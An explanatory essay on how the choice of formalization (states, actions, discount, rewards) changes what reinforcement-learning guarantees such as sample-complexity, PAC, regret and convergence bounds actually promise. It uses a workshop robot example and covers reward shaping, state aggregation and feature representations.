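# How the choice of problem formalization changes what a learning guarantee promises

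## What a learning guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, observing what happens and collecting numerical rewards. A learning guarantee is a theorem that, if certain assumptions hold, such a program will perform at least at a specified level after a specified amount of experience.

Theorems apply to mathematical problems, so someone has to turn the task into one by deciding what counts as a state, an action, a time step, a reward and a success. These decisions are the *formalization* of the task. Most tasks have several reasonable formalizations, and a bound can be exponentially larger under one than under another, even though the machine and its job are the same. Anyone using the theorem as evidence about a real system, for example in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for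 a stated use), has to read the formalization as closely as the theorem.

### A robot on a track

Suppose a small robot runs along a straight track in a workshop. It has four actuators, each either on or off: a forward motor, a reverse motor, an arm and a gripper. Together they allow 2⁴ = 16 joint actions. Majeed and Hutter (2020) observe in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* that robot actuators are a natural case of an action made up of several smaller decisions. A sensor reports one of 50 positions. One position has a shelf of parts, and another, some distance away, has a bin. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each part it drops into the bin and nothing otherwise. The motors sometimes stall, which leaves the robot where it was. One end of the track is open, and if the robot drives off it, it stays on the floor permanently and the sensor reports the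 fiftieth position.

The robot's *history* is everything it has observed, received and done so far. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, writes a history as a string of observations, rewards and actions that ends with the latest observation and reward. With 50 possible readings, 2 rewards and 16 actions, there are about 7 × 10³⁰ possible strings by the tenth decision. No history repeats, since each is longer than the one before, so the robot cannot learn by counting what followed the same history in the past.

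The learner needs a *state*, a summary of the past that recurs. The sensor reading alone is not enough because it gives only the position, and the reward also depends on whether the gripper holds a part. Combining the position with whether the gripper holds a part is enough, and gives 50 × 2 = 100 states. A problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, when the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier.

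A *policy* is a rule that picks an action given the state or history. With only 100 states and 16 actions, there are 16¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. The *value* of a policy is the expected total of future rewards. Most of the theory discounts these rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away is worth 0.35 of a delivery now. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), here 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above this sum, which is also the usual measure of the *horizon*, the number of steps that matter. Other theorems use no discount and divide experience into episodes of a fixed length H.

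### One guarantee, clause by clause

A typical guarantee runs as follows: for every environment in a class, with probability at least 1−δ, after N samples, the learner's policy has a value within ε of the best in a comparison class. A sharp recent instance comes from Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. Their learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and has a sampler, a device that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. It draws the same number of samples for every pair of state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and solves the estimated MDP as if it were the true one. With S states and A actions, this many samples suffice:

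N = SA · 37² · ln(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

For the robot with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 18 million samples for each of the 1,600 pairs, or 29 billion in total.

The class of environments is every MDP with 100 states and 16 actions. The guarantee is worst-case, so the number has to be large enough for the hardest MDP of that size, and the robot's own problem may be much easier. The theorem applies only if the robot's problem is in this class. The problem would have fallen outside it if the engineers had used position alone as the state.

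The probability 1−δ is over the random draw of samples. A δ of 0.05 means that about one training run in twenty may end with a bad policy. δ is easily misread as the chance that a trained robot drives off the track on a given afternoon, which is a different quantity.

N counts single transitions from the sampler. A simulator can supply these, but someone would have to carry a physical robot to each position and load or empty its gripper. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the corresponding rate for a learner that has to explore for itself as SAH³/ε², but this rate counts episodes of H transitions each. The environment in that setting may also behave differently at each step of the episode, so there is more to learn. Two bounds with the same exponent can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of data.

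The error ε is in units of reward, so for the robot ε = 1 equals the reward for one immediate delivery. The comparison class is the set of all policies on the 100 states. In an MDP, at least one of these policies does at least as well as any rule that uses the history, but under other formalizations the class might not contain such a policy.

So the formalization determines the class, the unit of N, the scale of ε and the comparison class. The user still has to choose δ, the numerical tolerance and the algorithm.

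### What each symbol costs

Theorists call a bound of this kind *tabular*, because the learner keeps a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Changing one thing at a time in Zurek and Chen's formula gives these figures for the robot:

| Setting | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| S = 100, A = 16, γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| A fifth actuator (A = 32) | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Positions a hundred times finer (S = 10,000) | 3.9 × 10¹² |
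| γ = 0.99 | 2.9 × 10¹³ |
| γ = 0.99 and ε = 10 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| δ = 0.0005 | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ |

Higher confidence requires little extra data, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The data required grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of states and actions, because nothing the learner finds out at position 12 carries over to position 13. Each additional actuator doubles the number of joint actions, so ten actuators would give 1,024.

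The horizon adds most to the sample requirement, which grows roughly as H³, where H is 1/(1−γ) and logarithms are ignored. A rough calculation shows why. The total reward of a run cannot exceed H, so its variance cannot exceed H². That variance is spread over H steps, so each step contributes about H on average. With n samples per pair, the error is then about √(H/n) per step and H^1.5/√n in total, and bringing the total down to ε takes n = H³/ε². A simpler calculation uses only the fact that the value of the next state lies between 0 and H. It gives an error of about H/√n per step and H²/√n in total, and so a looser requirement of n = H⁴/ε². Zurek and Chen's proof rests on a careful version of the variance argument, which goes back to earlier work.

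A value of γ = 0.99, as in some rows of the table, can result from shorter time steps alone. Suppose the engineers split each one-second step into ten. To give the future the same weight per second, they have to raise γ from 0.9 to about 0.99. If a delivery still earns 1 and ε stays at 1, the bound grows nearly a thousandfold, even though the robot is no harder to control. If they instead let ε grow in proportion to the largest possible value, the bound's factor of H³ becomes H, and the bound grows only tenfold. The meaning of "cubic in the horizon" therefore depends on whether ε is a fixed error or a fixed fraction of the largest possible value.

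To tell how much of this sample count is due to the problem and how much to the method or the proof, we need a lower bound, a theorem that no method can succeed with fewer samples. The proofs usually embed a slot-machine problem in an MDP. In the version in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the learner has to find the best of A arms with nearly equal success rates, and discounting carries the effect of a wrong choice back to earlier states. Zurek and Chen build (S−1)(A−1) such problems, 1,485 at the robot's size, and prove that any method that fixes its sampling plan in advance needs on the order of SA·ln(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples to succeed on all of them. This matches their upper bound "up to constant factors", but the constants differ so much that, at ε = 0.1, the upper bound for the robot is 2.9 trillion samples and the lower bound about 19,000. The formula is therefore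 a good guide to how the number of samples scales, but a very poor estimate of how many this robot needs.

Upper bounds also fall when better proofs or algorithms are found. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) lists bounds for this same problem in which the exponent of 1/(1−γ) drops from 7, in a 1999 result, to 3. At γ = 0.99, this shrinks the term by a factor of 10⁸. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, had already reached the exponent 3, but for estimating the values of actions rather than finding a good policy. Lower bounds are also less settled than citations suggest. Zurek and Chen report gaps in the proof of one from 2013 and supply their own lower bound for policies.

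### Four kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers at least four sorts of theorem, and only some of them contain an N.

One kind of guarantee is that a small representation exists. Hutter proves that every environment, however complicated, has a map from histories to a limited number of states that still supports a nearly optimal policy, but the theorem doesn't involve a learner. The map groups histories by the optimal values of their actions, and as Hutter remarks, anyone who knew those values would already have the optimal policy and wouldn't need the map. The result is therefore useful only with a method that finds such a map from data. It is worth separating "representation guarantees" from "convergence guarantees", as Majeed (2021) does by giving them separate chapters in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on the same framework.

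*Sample complexity* is the amount of data that suffices to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1−δ. Bounds on it, such as the tabular bound, are usually called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses a variant for learners that never stop acting. It requires that, with probability 1−δ, the number of episodes in which the learner falls short by more than ε stays below a fixed polynomial. Neither version limits errors smaller than ε. A learner can therefore lose more than ε/2 in every episode forever and still satisfy the PAC condition, and many PAC algorithms do, because they stop learning once they are good enough.

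*Regret* is the total reward a learner loses over time compared with the best policy in the comparison class. A regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes might mean that the robot lost a whole delivery in each of 100 episodes, or a hundredth of a delivery in every episode. Dann and colleagues object to this ambiguity in medicine, where a few severe complications and many mild side effects can add up to the same regret. An algorithm with optimal regret may make arbitrarily bad mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough.

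Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound, for small ε, and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their proof uses two slot machines. A learner with a finite PAC bound must at some point stop trying the machine that looks worse. In another pair of machines, the neglected one is actually better, but the learner has some chance of seeing the same early results, giving up on the better machine, and losing a constant amount per round from then on. A PAC bound can be converted into a regret bound that holds with high probability for a number of episodes fixed in advance, but this bound grows as T^(2/3) over T episodes, while the best bounds grow as √T. For a million episodes, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter condition, Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of mistakes at every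 ε simultaneously and implies convergence, a PAC bound and a good high-probability regret bound.

A regret bound can also look better than it is because its leading term may dominate only after a very large number of episodes. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) proves a regret bound of order √(SAK) over K episodes, plus a start-up term of order S⁸A³. Apart from logarithms, neither term depends on the horizon. For the robot, however, the start-up term is 4 × 10¹⁹, and √(SAK) exceeds it only after roughly 10³⁶ episodes. Whether the start-up term can be avoided is an open question.

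Finally, there is *convergence in the limit*, where the learner's shortfall eventually goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes a strong form, in which the shortfall itself goes to zero, from a weak form, in which only its average over time does, so the learner may keep making bad mistakes forever, but less and less often. Both forms compare the learner with the best it could do from its current history, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) spells out. Once the robot lies on the floor and every action earns nothing, the best achievable value is zero, so the robot counts as optimal. Worse, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain high reward.

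Regret measured from the start does include the loss from the robot's fall. This is why sublinear regret is impossible in general environments, as the same work notes, and becomes possible only if the environment is assumed to be recoverable, meaning roughly that mistakes can be undone. The episodic theorems build in such an assumption, because each episode starts with the robot back on the track.

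### Three relations between formalizations

Two formalizations of the same task can be related exactly or approximately, or the second can simply allow fewer policies than the first.

An *equivalent reformulation* is a second formalization whose policies translate back to the first with their values preserved up to a known scaling or shift. Replacing the robot's histories with its 100 states is an example. In Hutter's proof, D is the largest gap, over all histories and actions, between the optimal value computed from the history and the one computed from the state. Both values satisfy the same recursion, reward now plus γ times the value next, with the same rewards and probabilities. The gap now is therefore at most γ times the gap one step later, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

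In an *approximation with bounded loss*, the second formalization distorts the values, but a theorem limits the resulting loss. Suppose the engineers merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most a small ε. Hutter shows that the best policy of a suitably averaged small MDP then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in the original problem. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 points, and the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 200 points, which is not useful because no policy can earn more than 100.

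A *restriction* removes policies and comes with no such cap. If the controller sees only the robot's position, the number of policies falls from 16¹⁰⁰ to 16⁵⁰, and every good one is gone. Somewhere between the shelf and the bin, the robot has to go one way when it carries a part and the other way when it is empty. A deterministic controller that sees only the position always chooses the same direction there, so it delivers at most one part. A guarantee that the learner gets within ε of the best *such* policy could still be correct.

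Restricting the set of policies can mislead even when the best policy remains in the set. In an example of Hutter's with discount factor γ = 0, there are two raw states and two actions. Action α earns 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second, while action β earns 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first state, while β leads to either state with equal probability. Merging the states leaves only two of the four policies, "always α" and "always β". The merged model values α at 1/6, its reward in the first state, and β at 1/4, the average of its two rewards, so it wrongly ranks β above α.

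### Reward shaping

The smallest interesting case of exact equivalence leaves states and actions alone and changes only the rewards. The robot earns nothing until its first delivery, so an engineer may want to add hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are harmless. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

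F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonuses don't change which policy is best. Along any run, the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In their sum, every potential after the first cancels. If Φ is bounded, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep the same order.

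*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still earn a bonus, although people sometimes summarize this result by saying that it can't. If every state has potential −10 and γ = 0.9, each move earns a bonus of 1, whether or not it is part of a loop. The discounted bonuses add up to 10 for every policy, so going round in circles brings no advantage. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the rewards, any other bonus for transitions can make a worse policy optimal in some MDP. For example, a robot that is rewarded for each step towards the bin but not penalized for steps away may do best by shuttling back and forth forever with the same part.

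These results concern which policy is best, not how quickly it is learned. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every move. He compared a learner that receives the shaping bonus with one that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experience, both make identical updates at every step, and under the usual ways of choosing actions they also behave identically. Shaping a Q-learner's rewards is therefore equivalent to changing its initial estimates, which can greatly affect learning speed. With initial estimates below the true values, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once, whereas with optimistic estimates in a deterministic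 environment the time is polynomial. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) likewise states that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

Zurek and Chen's learner, by contrast, plans in an estimated MDP, and the shaping theorem holds for that MDP as for any other. If the learner applies the bonus to its sampled transitions, an exact planner finds the same best policies from the same data, so shaping neither helps nor hurts. The sample bound can still change, even though the learning does not. With potentials between 0 and 10, the shaped rewards run from −10 to 10. An engineer who rescales them to the range from 0 to 1, as Zurek and Chen's theorem requires, shrinks ε by a factor of 20 and so multiplies the bound by 400. The shaped reward also depends on the next state, which their theorem does not strictly allow.

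Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that a hint can speed up learning, though their method does not use the potential formula. The hint is a rough guess Ṽ of the optimal values, given with a factor β such that the true optimal value never exceeds βṼ. The learner explores by adding a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, and it uses the hint to scale that bonus so that it explores less in states that cannot be worth much. It also caps its value estimates at βṼ. Once an action looks worse under that cap than the alternatives, the learner stops trying it, and so stops visiting any state that the learner could reach only through such actions.

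In the leading term of the regret bound, the states left after this pruning replace the full set, and H times the largest βṼ replaces H². If the robot had episodes of 100 steps and the largest βṼ were 7.5, the second change would reduce that factor from 10,000 to 750. In simulated mazes, the learner with both changes usually had the lowest regret. The gain was large in a corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end, where the hint ruled out the other half. It was much smaller in a corridor where there was nothing to rule out.

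Gupta and colleagues narrow the class of environments their guarantee covers. Their bound holds where the hint is accurate to within a factor of β. Someone has to know a β for which this is true, or let the learner choose one from a list of candidates as it learns. In their simulations, a moderately loose β did little harm, but a very loose one slowed learning, most of all in mazes with few paths to the goal.

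## Merging histories into a small number of states

Choosing the states usually matters more than shaping the reward, because the tabular sample bound grows with the number of states and because a bad choice can rule out every good policy. The engineer who chose the robot's 100 states already knew that only the position and the contents of the gripper mattered. In most tasks, nobody knows in advance which details matter. Theorists have therefore asked which histories a designer can merge into one state (*state aggregation*) and how much reward the learner can lose as a result.

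### When two states count as the same

The most cautious rule is to merge only states with the same future. Suppose a camera on the robot also reports whether the part in the gripper is red, green or blue, and the colour affects neither the motors nor the reward. The gripper is now either empty or holding a part of one of three colours, so there are 50 × 4 = 200 raw states. Merging the colours brings the number back to 100 and loses nothing.

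Theorists call this relation *bisimulation* or, as in the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), model-irrelevance. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each merged state. The condition must refer to merged states because a red part stays red, so "holding red" and "holding green" never lead to the same raw state. The merged problem is again an MDP, and every value stays the same because the largest gap D satisfies D ≤ γD.

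Good control requires less than this. An *action value* is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following some policy, and it is optimal if that policy is the best one. Walsh, Li and Littman list five criteria for merging states in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, taken from a classification they published in 2006. The table orders them from strictest to loosest.

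| What merged states must share | Planning in the merged model | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards and transition probabilities (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May never settle, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
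| The best action only | Can be wrong | Can converge to a wrong policy |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the looser criteria with a grid in which each state also has a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and is never worth taking. To preserve all optimal action values, the merged state must still include the colour, because it affects the value of that action. If only the best action and its value must be preserved, the two grid coordinates are enough. One coordinate alone determines the best action, but a planner given only that coordinate computes a bad policy, so it is not safe to merge two states just because they share a best action.

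Real states rarely match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, replaced equality with similarity up to ε and bounded the resulting loss for four criteria. If the optimal action values agree within ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ)², the same bound as Hutter's. If instead the rewards and transition probabilities agree within ε, their bound is

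2ε · (1 + γ(S−1)) / (1−γ)³

where S is the number of raw states. For 100 raw states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,800 points, when no policy can earn more than 10. An engineer who wanted to limit the loss to 2 points would need the rewards and probabilities to agree within about 0.00001. S enters the formula because small differences in the probability of reaching each state can add up over all the states.

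So the criterion that is strictest when states match exactly gives a much weaker guarantee when they match only roughly. The comparison is slightly unfair, since one ε measures a single-step difference and the other a difference in long-run value. Similarity of rewards and transitions also has the practical advantage that an engineer with a model of the task can check it without first solving the task.

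### Hutter's construction

Hutter uses the criterion of similar optimal action values but drops the assumption that the original problem, or even the merged one, is an MDP. He calls the result extreme state aggregation, which has four steps.

1. A map φ assigns a state s = φ(h) to every history h. After history h and action a, the next state s′ and reward r′ have some probability P(s′, r′ | h, a). Two histories with the same state may have different probabilities here. In that case the merged process is not Markov, and the question of how likely s′ is after s has no single answer.

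2. For every state s and action a, a weighting B(h | s, a) distributes a total weight of 1 over the histories that φ maps to s.

3. The weights turn the many probabilities into one:

 p(s′, r′ | s, a) = Σₕ B(h | s, a) · P(s′, r′ | h, a)

These numbers define the *surrogate MDP*. It is Markov because p depends only on s and a, but it generally does not describe the process the learner goes through.

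4. A planner solves the surrogate MDP, and the learner uses the best action for s after every history that φ maps to s.

Surprisingly, the surrogate's optimal action values can be close to the true ones even though the surrogate may describe the environment falsely. Suppose that for each action the optimal values after any two merged histories differ by at most ε. Let D be the largest gap between a true optimal action value and the surrogate's value for the same action. The surrogate's value is a weighted average of the reward now plus γ times the surrogate's value of the next state. Replacing that next value with the true one changes the total by at most γD. The result is a weighted average of the true action values of the merged histories, so it is within ε of each of them. Therefore D ≤ γD + ε, which gives D ≤ ε/(1−γ).

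The bound doesn't depend on the weights, because any weighted average of numbers that lie within ε of one another also lies within ε of each. The surrogate's value may be too high by ε/(1−γ) for one action and too low by the same amount for another, so the action with the highest surrogate value can be worse than the best action by 2ε/(1−γ). If the learner makes such a mistake at every step, its total loss of reward is at most 1/(1−γ) times as large, or 2ε/(1−γ)².

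The error bound is smaller for estimating the value of a fixed policy than for finding the best one. If the policy takes the same action after all merged histories, and its own action values agree within ε across them, the surrogate's estimate of its value is off by at most ε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.1 points, compared with a possible loss of 2 points for a policy computed from the surrogate. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) develops separate merging criteria for estimating how a new policy would perform from data logged under an old one. Two policies that seldom visit the same raw states may follow similar paths through the merged ones, so the old data can cover more of what the new policy would do.

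The weights can come from the learner's experience instead of being chosen by hand. The learner counts how often each merged state and action led to each next state and reward, then divides by the number of visits to that state-action pair. Hutter shows that under fairly weak conditions these frequencies converge to a surrogate MDP whose weights reflect how often the learner's own behaviour produced each history. Majeed proves that, under suitable conditions, Q-learning also converges when merged histories have equal optimal action values, even if the merged process is not Markov.

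These are convergence results and contain no N. The tabular sample bound does not automatically apply, because it assumes independent samples, and in a merged problem the learner's earlier actions affect which of the merged histories it is in. Hutter suggests replacing the usual statistical inequalities with versions for dependent data. This approach has since produced a finite-sample guarantee for R-MAX, a standard exploration algorithm. The guarantee applies when merged states have similar rewards and transitions, but does not extend to Hutter's looser criterion.

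### Counting the states

Hutter's map limits the number of states by rounding the optimal action values. With rewards between 0 and 1, each optimal action value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The map divides this range into at most 1/(ε(1−γ)) + 1 intervals of width ε, and puts two histories in the same state if, for every action, their values fall into the same interval. Their values then agree within ε, as the theorem requires. With |A| actions, there are at most (1/(ε(1−γ)) + 1)^|A| states.

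Now let ε′ be the final loss that the designer will accept, so that ε = ε′(1−γ)²/2. Each action then has at most 2/(ε′(1−γ)³) + 1 intervals. The extra 1 is never larger than 1/(ε′(1−γ)³), since a loss above 1/(1−γ) is impossible and so not worth considering. The number of states is therefore at most

(3 / (ε′(1−γ)³))^|A|

This number does not depend on the environment. It is the same for a robot with 50 sensor readings and for one with a video camera and a year of recordings, which is why Hutter calls the aggregation extreme.

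The bound on the number of states is also very large. With γ = 0.9 and an accepted loss of 1 point, there are 3,000 intervals per action. Two actions would give 9 million states, and the robot's 16 actions give 4 × 10⁵⁵. The robot has more possible histories than that by its eighteenth decision, so merging them does eventually reduce the count, but no learner could visit so many states. Majeed and Hutter greatly reduce the number by splitting each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions.

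A particular task may need far fewer states than the bound allows. The robot's task has only 100 states in its original MDP, so there are at most 100 different lists of optimal action values, and all the other cells of the grid stay empty. The bound matters only for environments in which nobody can find a small exact description like this one.

Hutter would have preferred a coarser map that records only the best action and its approximate value. The number of states would then grow linearly with the number of actions instead of exponentially. When the values match exactly, he proves that the surrogate's policy is optimal. When they match only within ε, he bounds the error in the surrogate's values by 3ε/(1−γ)² but cannot bound the loss from following its policy, which he leaves as an open problem. The difficulty is that the surrogate's chosen action is nearly optimal on a weighted average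 over the merged histories, but it can still do very badly after a history with very little weight. Majeed's thesis includes experiments on conjectures about this kind of merging.

### Right values from a wrong model

Hutter's first example has four raw states, labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Actions have no effect, so the only question is whether the surrogate's values are correct. The numbers below use γ = 1/2.

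| Raw state | Reward | Probability that the next label ends in 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

Suppose we merge the states whose labels end in the same digit. The two states that end in 0 have equal values, as do the two that end in 1, so ε = 0. But the merged process is far from Markov. The probability of staying in the merged state "ends in 0" is 1/2 if the raw state is 00 and zero if it is 10, so the merger does not satisfy bisimulation.

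Suppose the weighting gives 00 and 10 equal weight. The surrogate then has a reward of 1/12 in the merged state and a probability of 1/4 of staying there. Its value is

1/12 + ½ · (¼ · 2/3 + ¾ · 4/3) = 2/3

which is correct. Any other weighting gives the same answer. More weight on 00 raises the immediate reward and makes the better group less likely as the next state, and the two effects cancel exactly.

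The surrogate gives the correct value but gets almost everything else wrong. For example, it gives a probability of 1/4 that the system will stay in the "ends in 0" group for another step, while the true probability is either 1/2 or 0. This error matters if the group represents something unwanted, such as a robot arm being outside its permitted area. Hutter's theorem covers only the discounted sum of the rewards specified in the formalization. Anyone who wants the probability of some other event needs either a merger that preserves that probability or a second analysis with a reward for the event.

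### A merger that reverses the ranking

In Hutter's other example, described in the previous section, action α is better than β in both raw states, but α has value 1/6 and β has value 1/4 in the merged model. The states are merged only because they share a best action, as in the last row of the table above. The optimal values of α in the two states are 1/6 and 1, so they agree only within ε = 5/6. With γ = 0, the loss bound is then 5/3. No policy can earn more than 1, so the theorem holds but gives no useful limit on the loss.

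The weighting causes the reversal. Hutter calculates each action's value from the states that the system visits if it always takes that action. Only β leads to the richer second state, so only β gets credit for it. A learner would get the same weights by testing each action in a long separate run. If the learner instead picks an action at random at every step, it spends three quarters of its time in the first state, whichever action it is about to take. Its average reward is then 3/8 for α and 1/8 for β, which ranks them correctly.

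The method of collecting data does not affect the loss bound when the optimal action values agree. Otherwise, two reasonable ways of collecting data can lead to opposite conclusions, even with the same map and environment. Hutter notes that this example works for every γ below 2/5 and that others exist for every γ below 1, so the problem is not limited to short horizons.

### Finding the map

Some other maps, like Hutter's, presuppose the solution they are meant to help find. Abel and colleagues say that exact abstractions often require solving the task first, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". Jong and Stone write in a set of slides that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies".

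A designer can't simply guess a map from histories to states and then test it. No history repeats, so the designer cannot in general determine the true optimal values, even with unlimited data from one run. The surrogate's consistency is no evidence that the map is good, because its values satisfy its own equations for any map, including one that puts every history into a single state. Hutter accepts that the conditions of his theorem "cannot be verified in practice".

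Hutter replies that the theorem justifies a search through a large collection of candidate maps, at least one of which is assumed to preserve the optimal values and policy. To compare two candidates, the learner forms the finer map that records both of their states and solves its surrogate. If the resulting optimal values and actions are constant within each state of the first candidate, but not within each state of the second, the first is better. With unlimited data, a complete search finds an exact map, and if the collection is rich enough, it finds one with the fewest states. Earlier methods looked for a map that makes the merged process Markov. Hutter's theorem shows that the search can drop this requirement and so accept maps with far fewer states.

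I think that is at most a research programme, and Hutter describes this part of his paper as a collection of ideas.

Real data is finite, so a learner can only estimate each surrogate's values, and it needs a statistical test of whether two values are close enough. The existing algorithms closest to what he needs have regret guarantees, but these assume that at least one candidate map gives a true MDP, and they measure average reward, whereas his theorems use discounted reward. In 2014 no algorithm had a regret or PAC guarantee for learning a map without the Markov assumption. Seven years later, Majeed's thesis still offers "a series of ideas" for designing one.

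Choosing among candidate maps also requires data. A coarse map may merge states that differ, while a fine one leaves little data for each state. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies this choice when the quality of the maps is unknown. Earlier guarantees either grew exponentially with the horizon or depended on the total number of states in all the candidate maps. Adding maps makes it more likely that a good one is present, but under the second kind of guarantee it also increases the amount of data needed to find it.

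Walsh and colleagues propose using related tasks to learn which variables to keep. Their algorithm solves a sample of these tasks and keeps every variable that mattered in at least one. The learner ignores the rest in the new task. The guarantee assumes a large sample of earlier tasks. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the algorithm may have dropped a variable that the new task needs.

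Symmetry is another source of maps. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends Hutter's bounds from merging states to merging state-action pairs. In a room with two mirror-image halves, for instance, going left in one half can count as the same choice as going right in the other. A designer can often see such a symmetry without knowing any optimal values.

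### Approximate features

Most modern systems use *features* instead of merging states outright. Features are a list of d numbers, often the output of a neural network, that describe a pair of state and action. The system estimates the pair's value as a weighted sum of these numbers. Merging is the special case in which each feature is 1 for the members of one group and 0 for everything else. If Hutter's result generalizes, features that approximate every value within ε would be enough for learning a good policy quickly.

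Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a good representation is not sufficient. In their example, the learner moves through a tree, going left or right at each level, and exactly one of the final positions has a reward of 1. With 30 levels, there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million, final positions. The learner knows the whole tree except for the location of the reward, so it has to try about half of the final positions on average.

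Suppose each position now has a random list of d numbers, its features, scaled to length 1. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the product of two different lists is close to 0, while the product of a list with itself is 1. If the weights are the rewarded position's own list, the weighted sum is 1 at that position and nearly 0 everywhere else, close to the correct value at every position. About 16,000 features are enough to keep the error below 0.1 at all 537 million positions. But the features are drawn without reference to the reward's location, so they cannot help the learner find the reward.

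A small error means that a merger contains real information about the solution, though it may mean nothing for a large set of features. If a merged group contains the rewarded position and an empty one, their values differ by 1, so the error is plain. Grouping the branching points by their optimal action values would leave only three groups, with the reward to the left, to the right or nowhere below, but nobody can construct this grouping without knowing where the reward is.

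Van Roy and Dong turned this observation into a condition on ε√d, the error multiplied by the square root of the number of features, in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019). Blindly drawn features work only if ε√d is large, as in the example, where it is about 12.7. If a learner may fall short of the best reward by 1/4, fast learning is possible whenever ε√d is at most 0.01. With 16,000 features, that means an error below 0.00008, and about 440,000 trials would then be enough. Features that accurate must depend on where the reward is. They chose the 0.01 threshold for simplicity, and their result also covers some larger values.

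*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) states the same trade-off in terms of the error the user will tolerate. The learner chooses a small, well-spread set of actions, observes their rewards, and fits the weights by least squares. Each observation can differ from the best weighted sum by ε, and these differences can add up to an error of about ε√(2d) at an action the learner never tried. A user who accepts a final error slightly above 2ε(1 + √(2d)) needs only about 4d·log log d + 16 observations, however many actions there are.

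With 10,000 features and ε = 0.001, the fast algorithm needs about 89,000 observations to reach a final error of 0.29. For a final error of 0.002, some feature sets require at least 10¹³⁵ observations with any method. The exponential bound and the fast algorithm are therefore both correct, because they apply to different final errors. Du and colleagues agree, and add in a later version of their paper that the replies confirm how their lower bound depends on ε and d.

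Over many steps the error grows further. Given a sampler and features that approximate the values of all policies to within ε, Lattimore and colleagues find a policy whose loss is of order ε√d/(1−γ)². Hutter's bound for merging has the same dependence on the horizon but no factor of √d, because an error in one group does not spread to the estimates for another. However, merging requires a separate feature for every group and action, and there may be very many groups.

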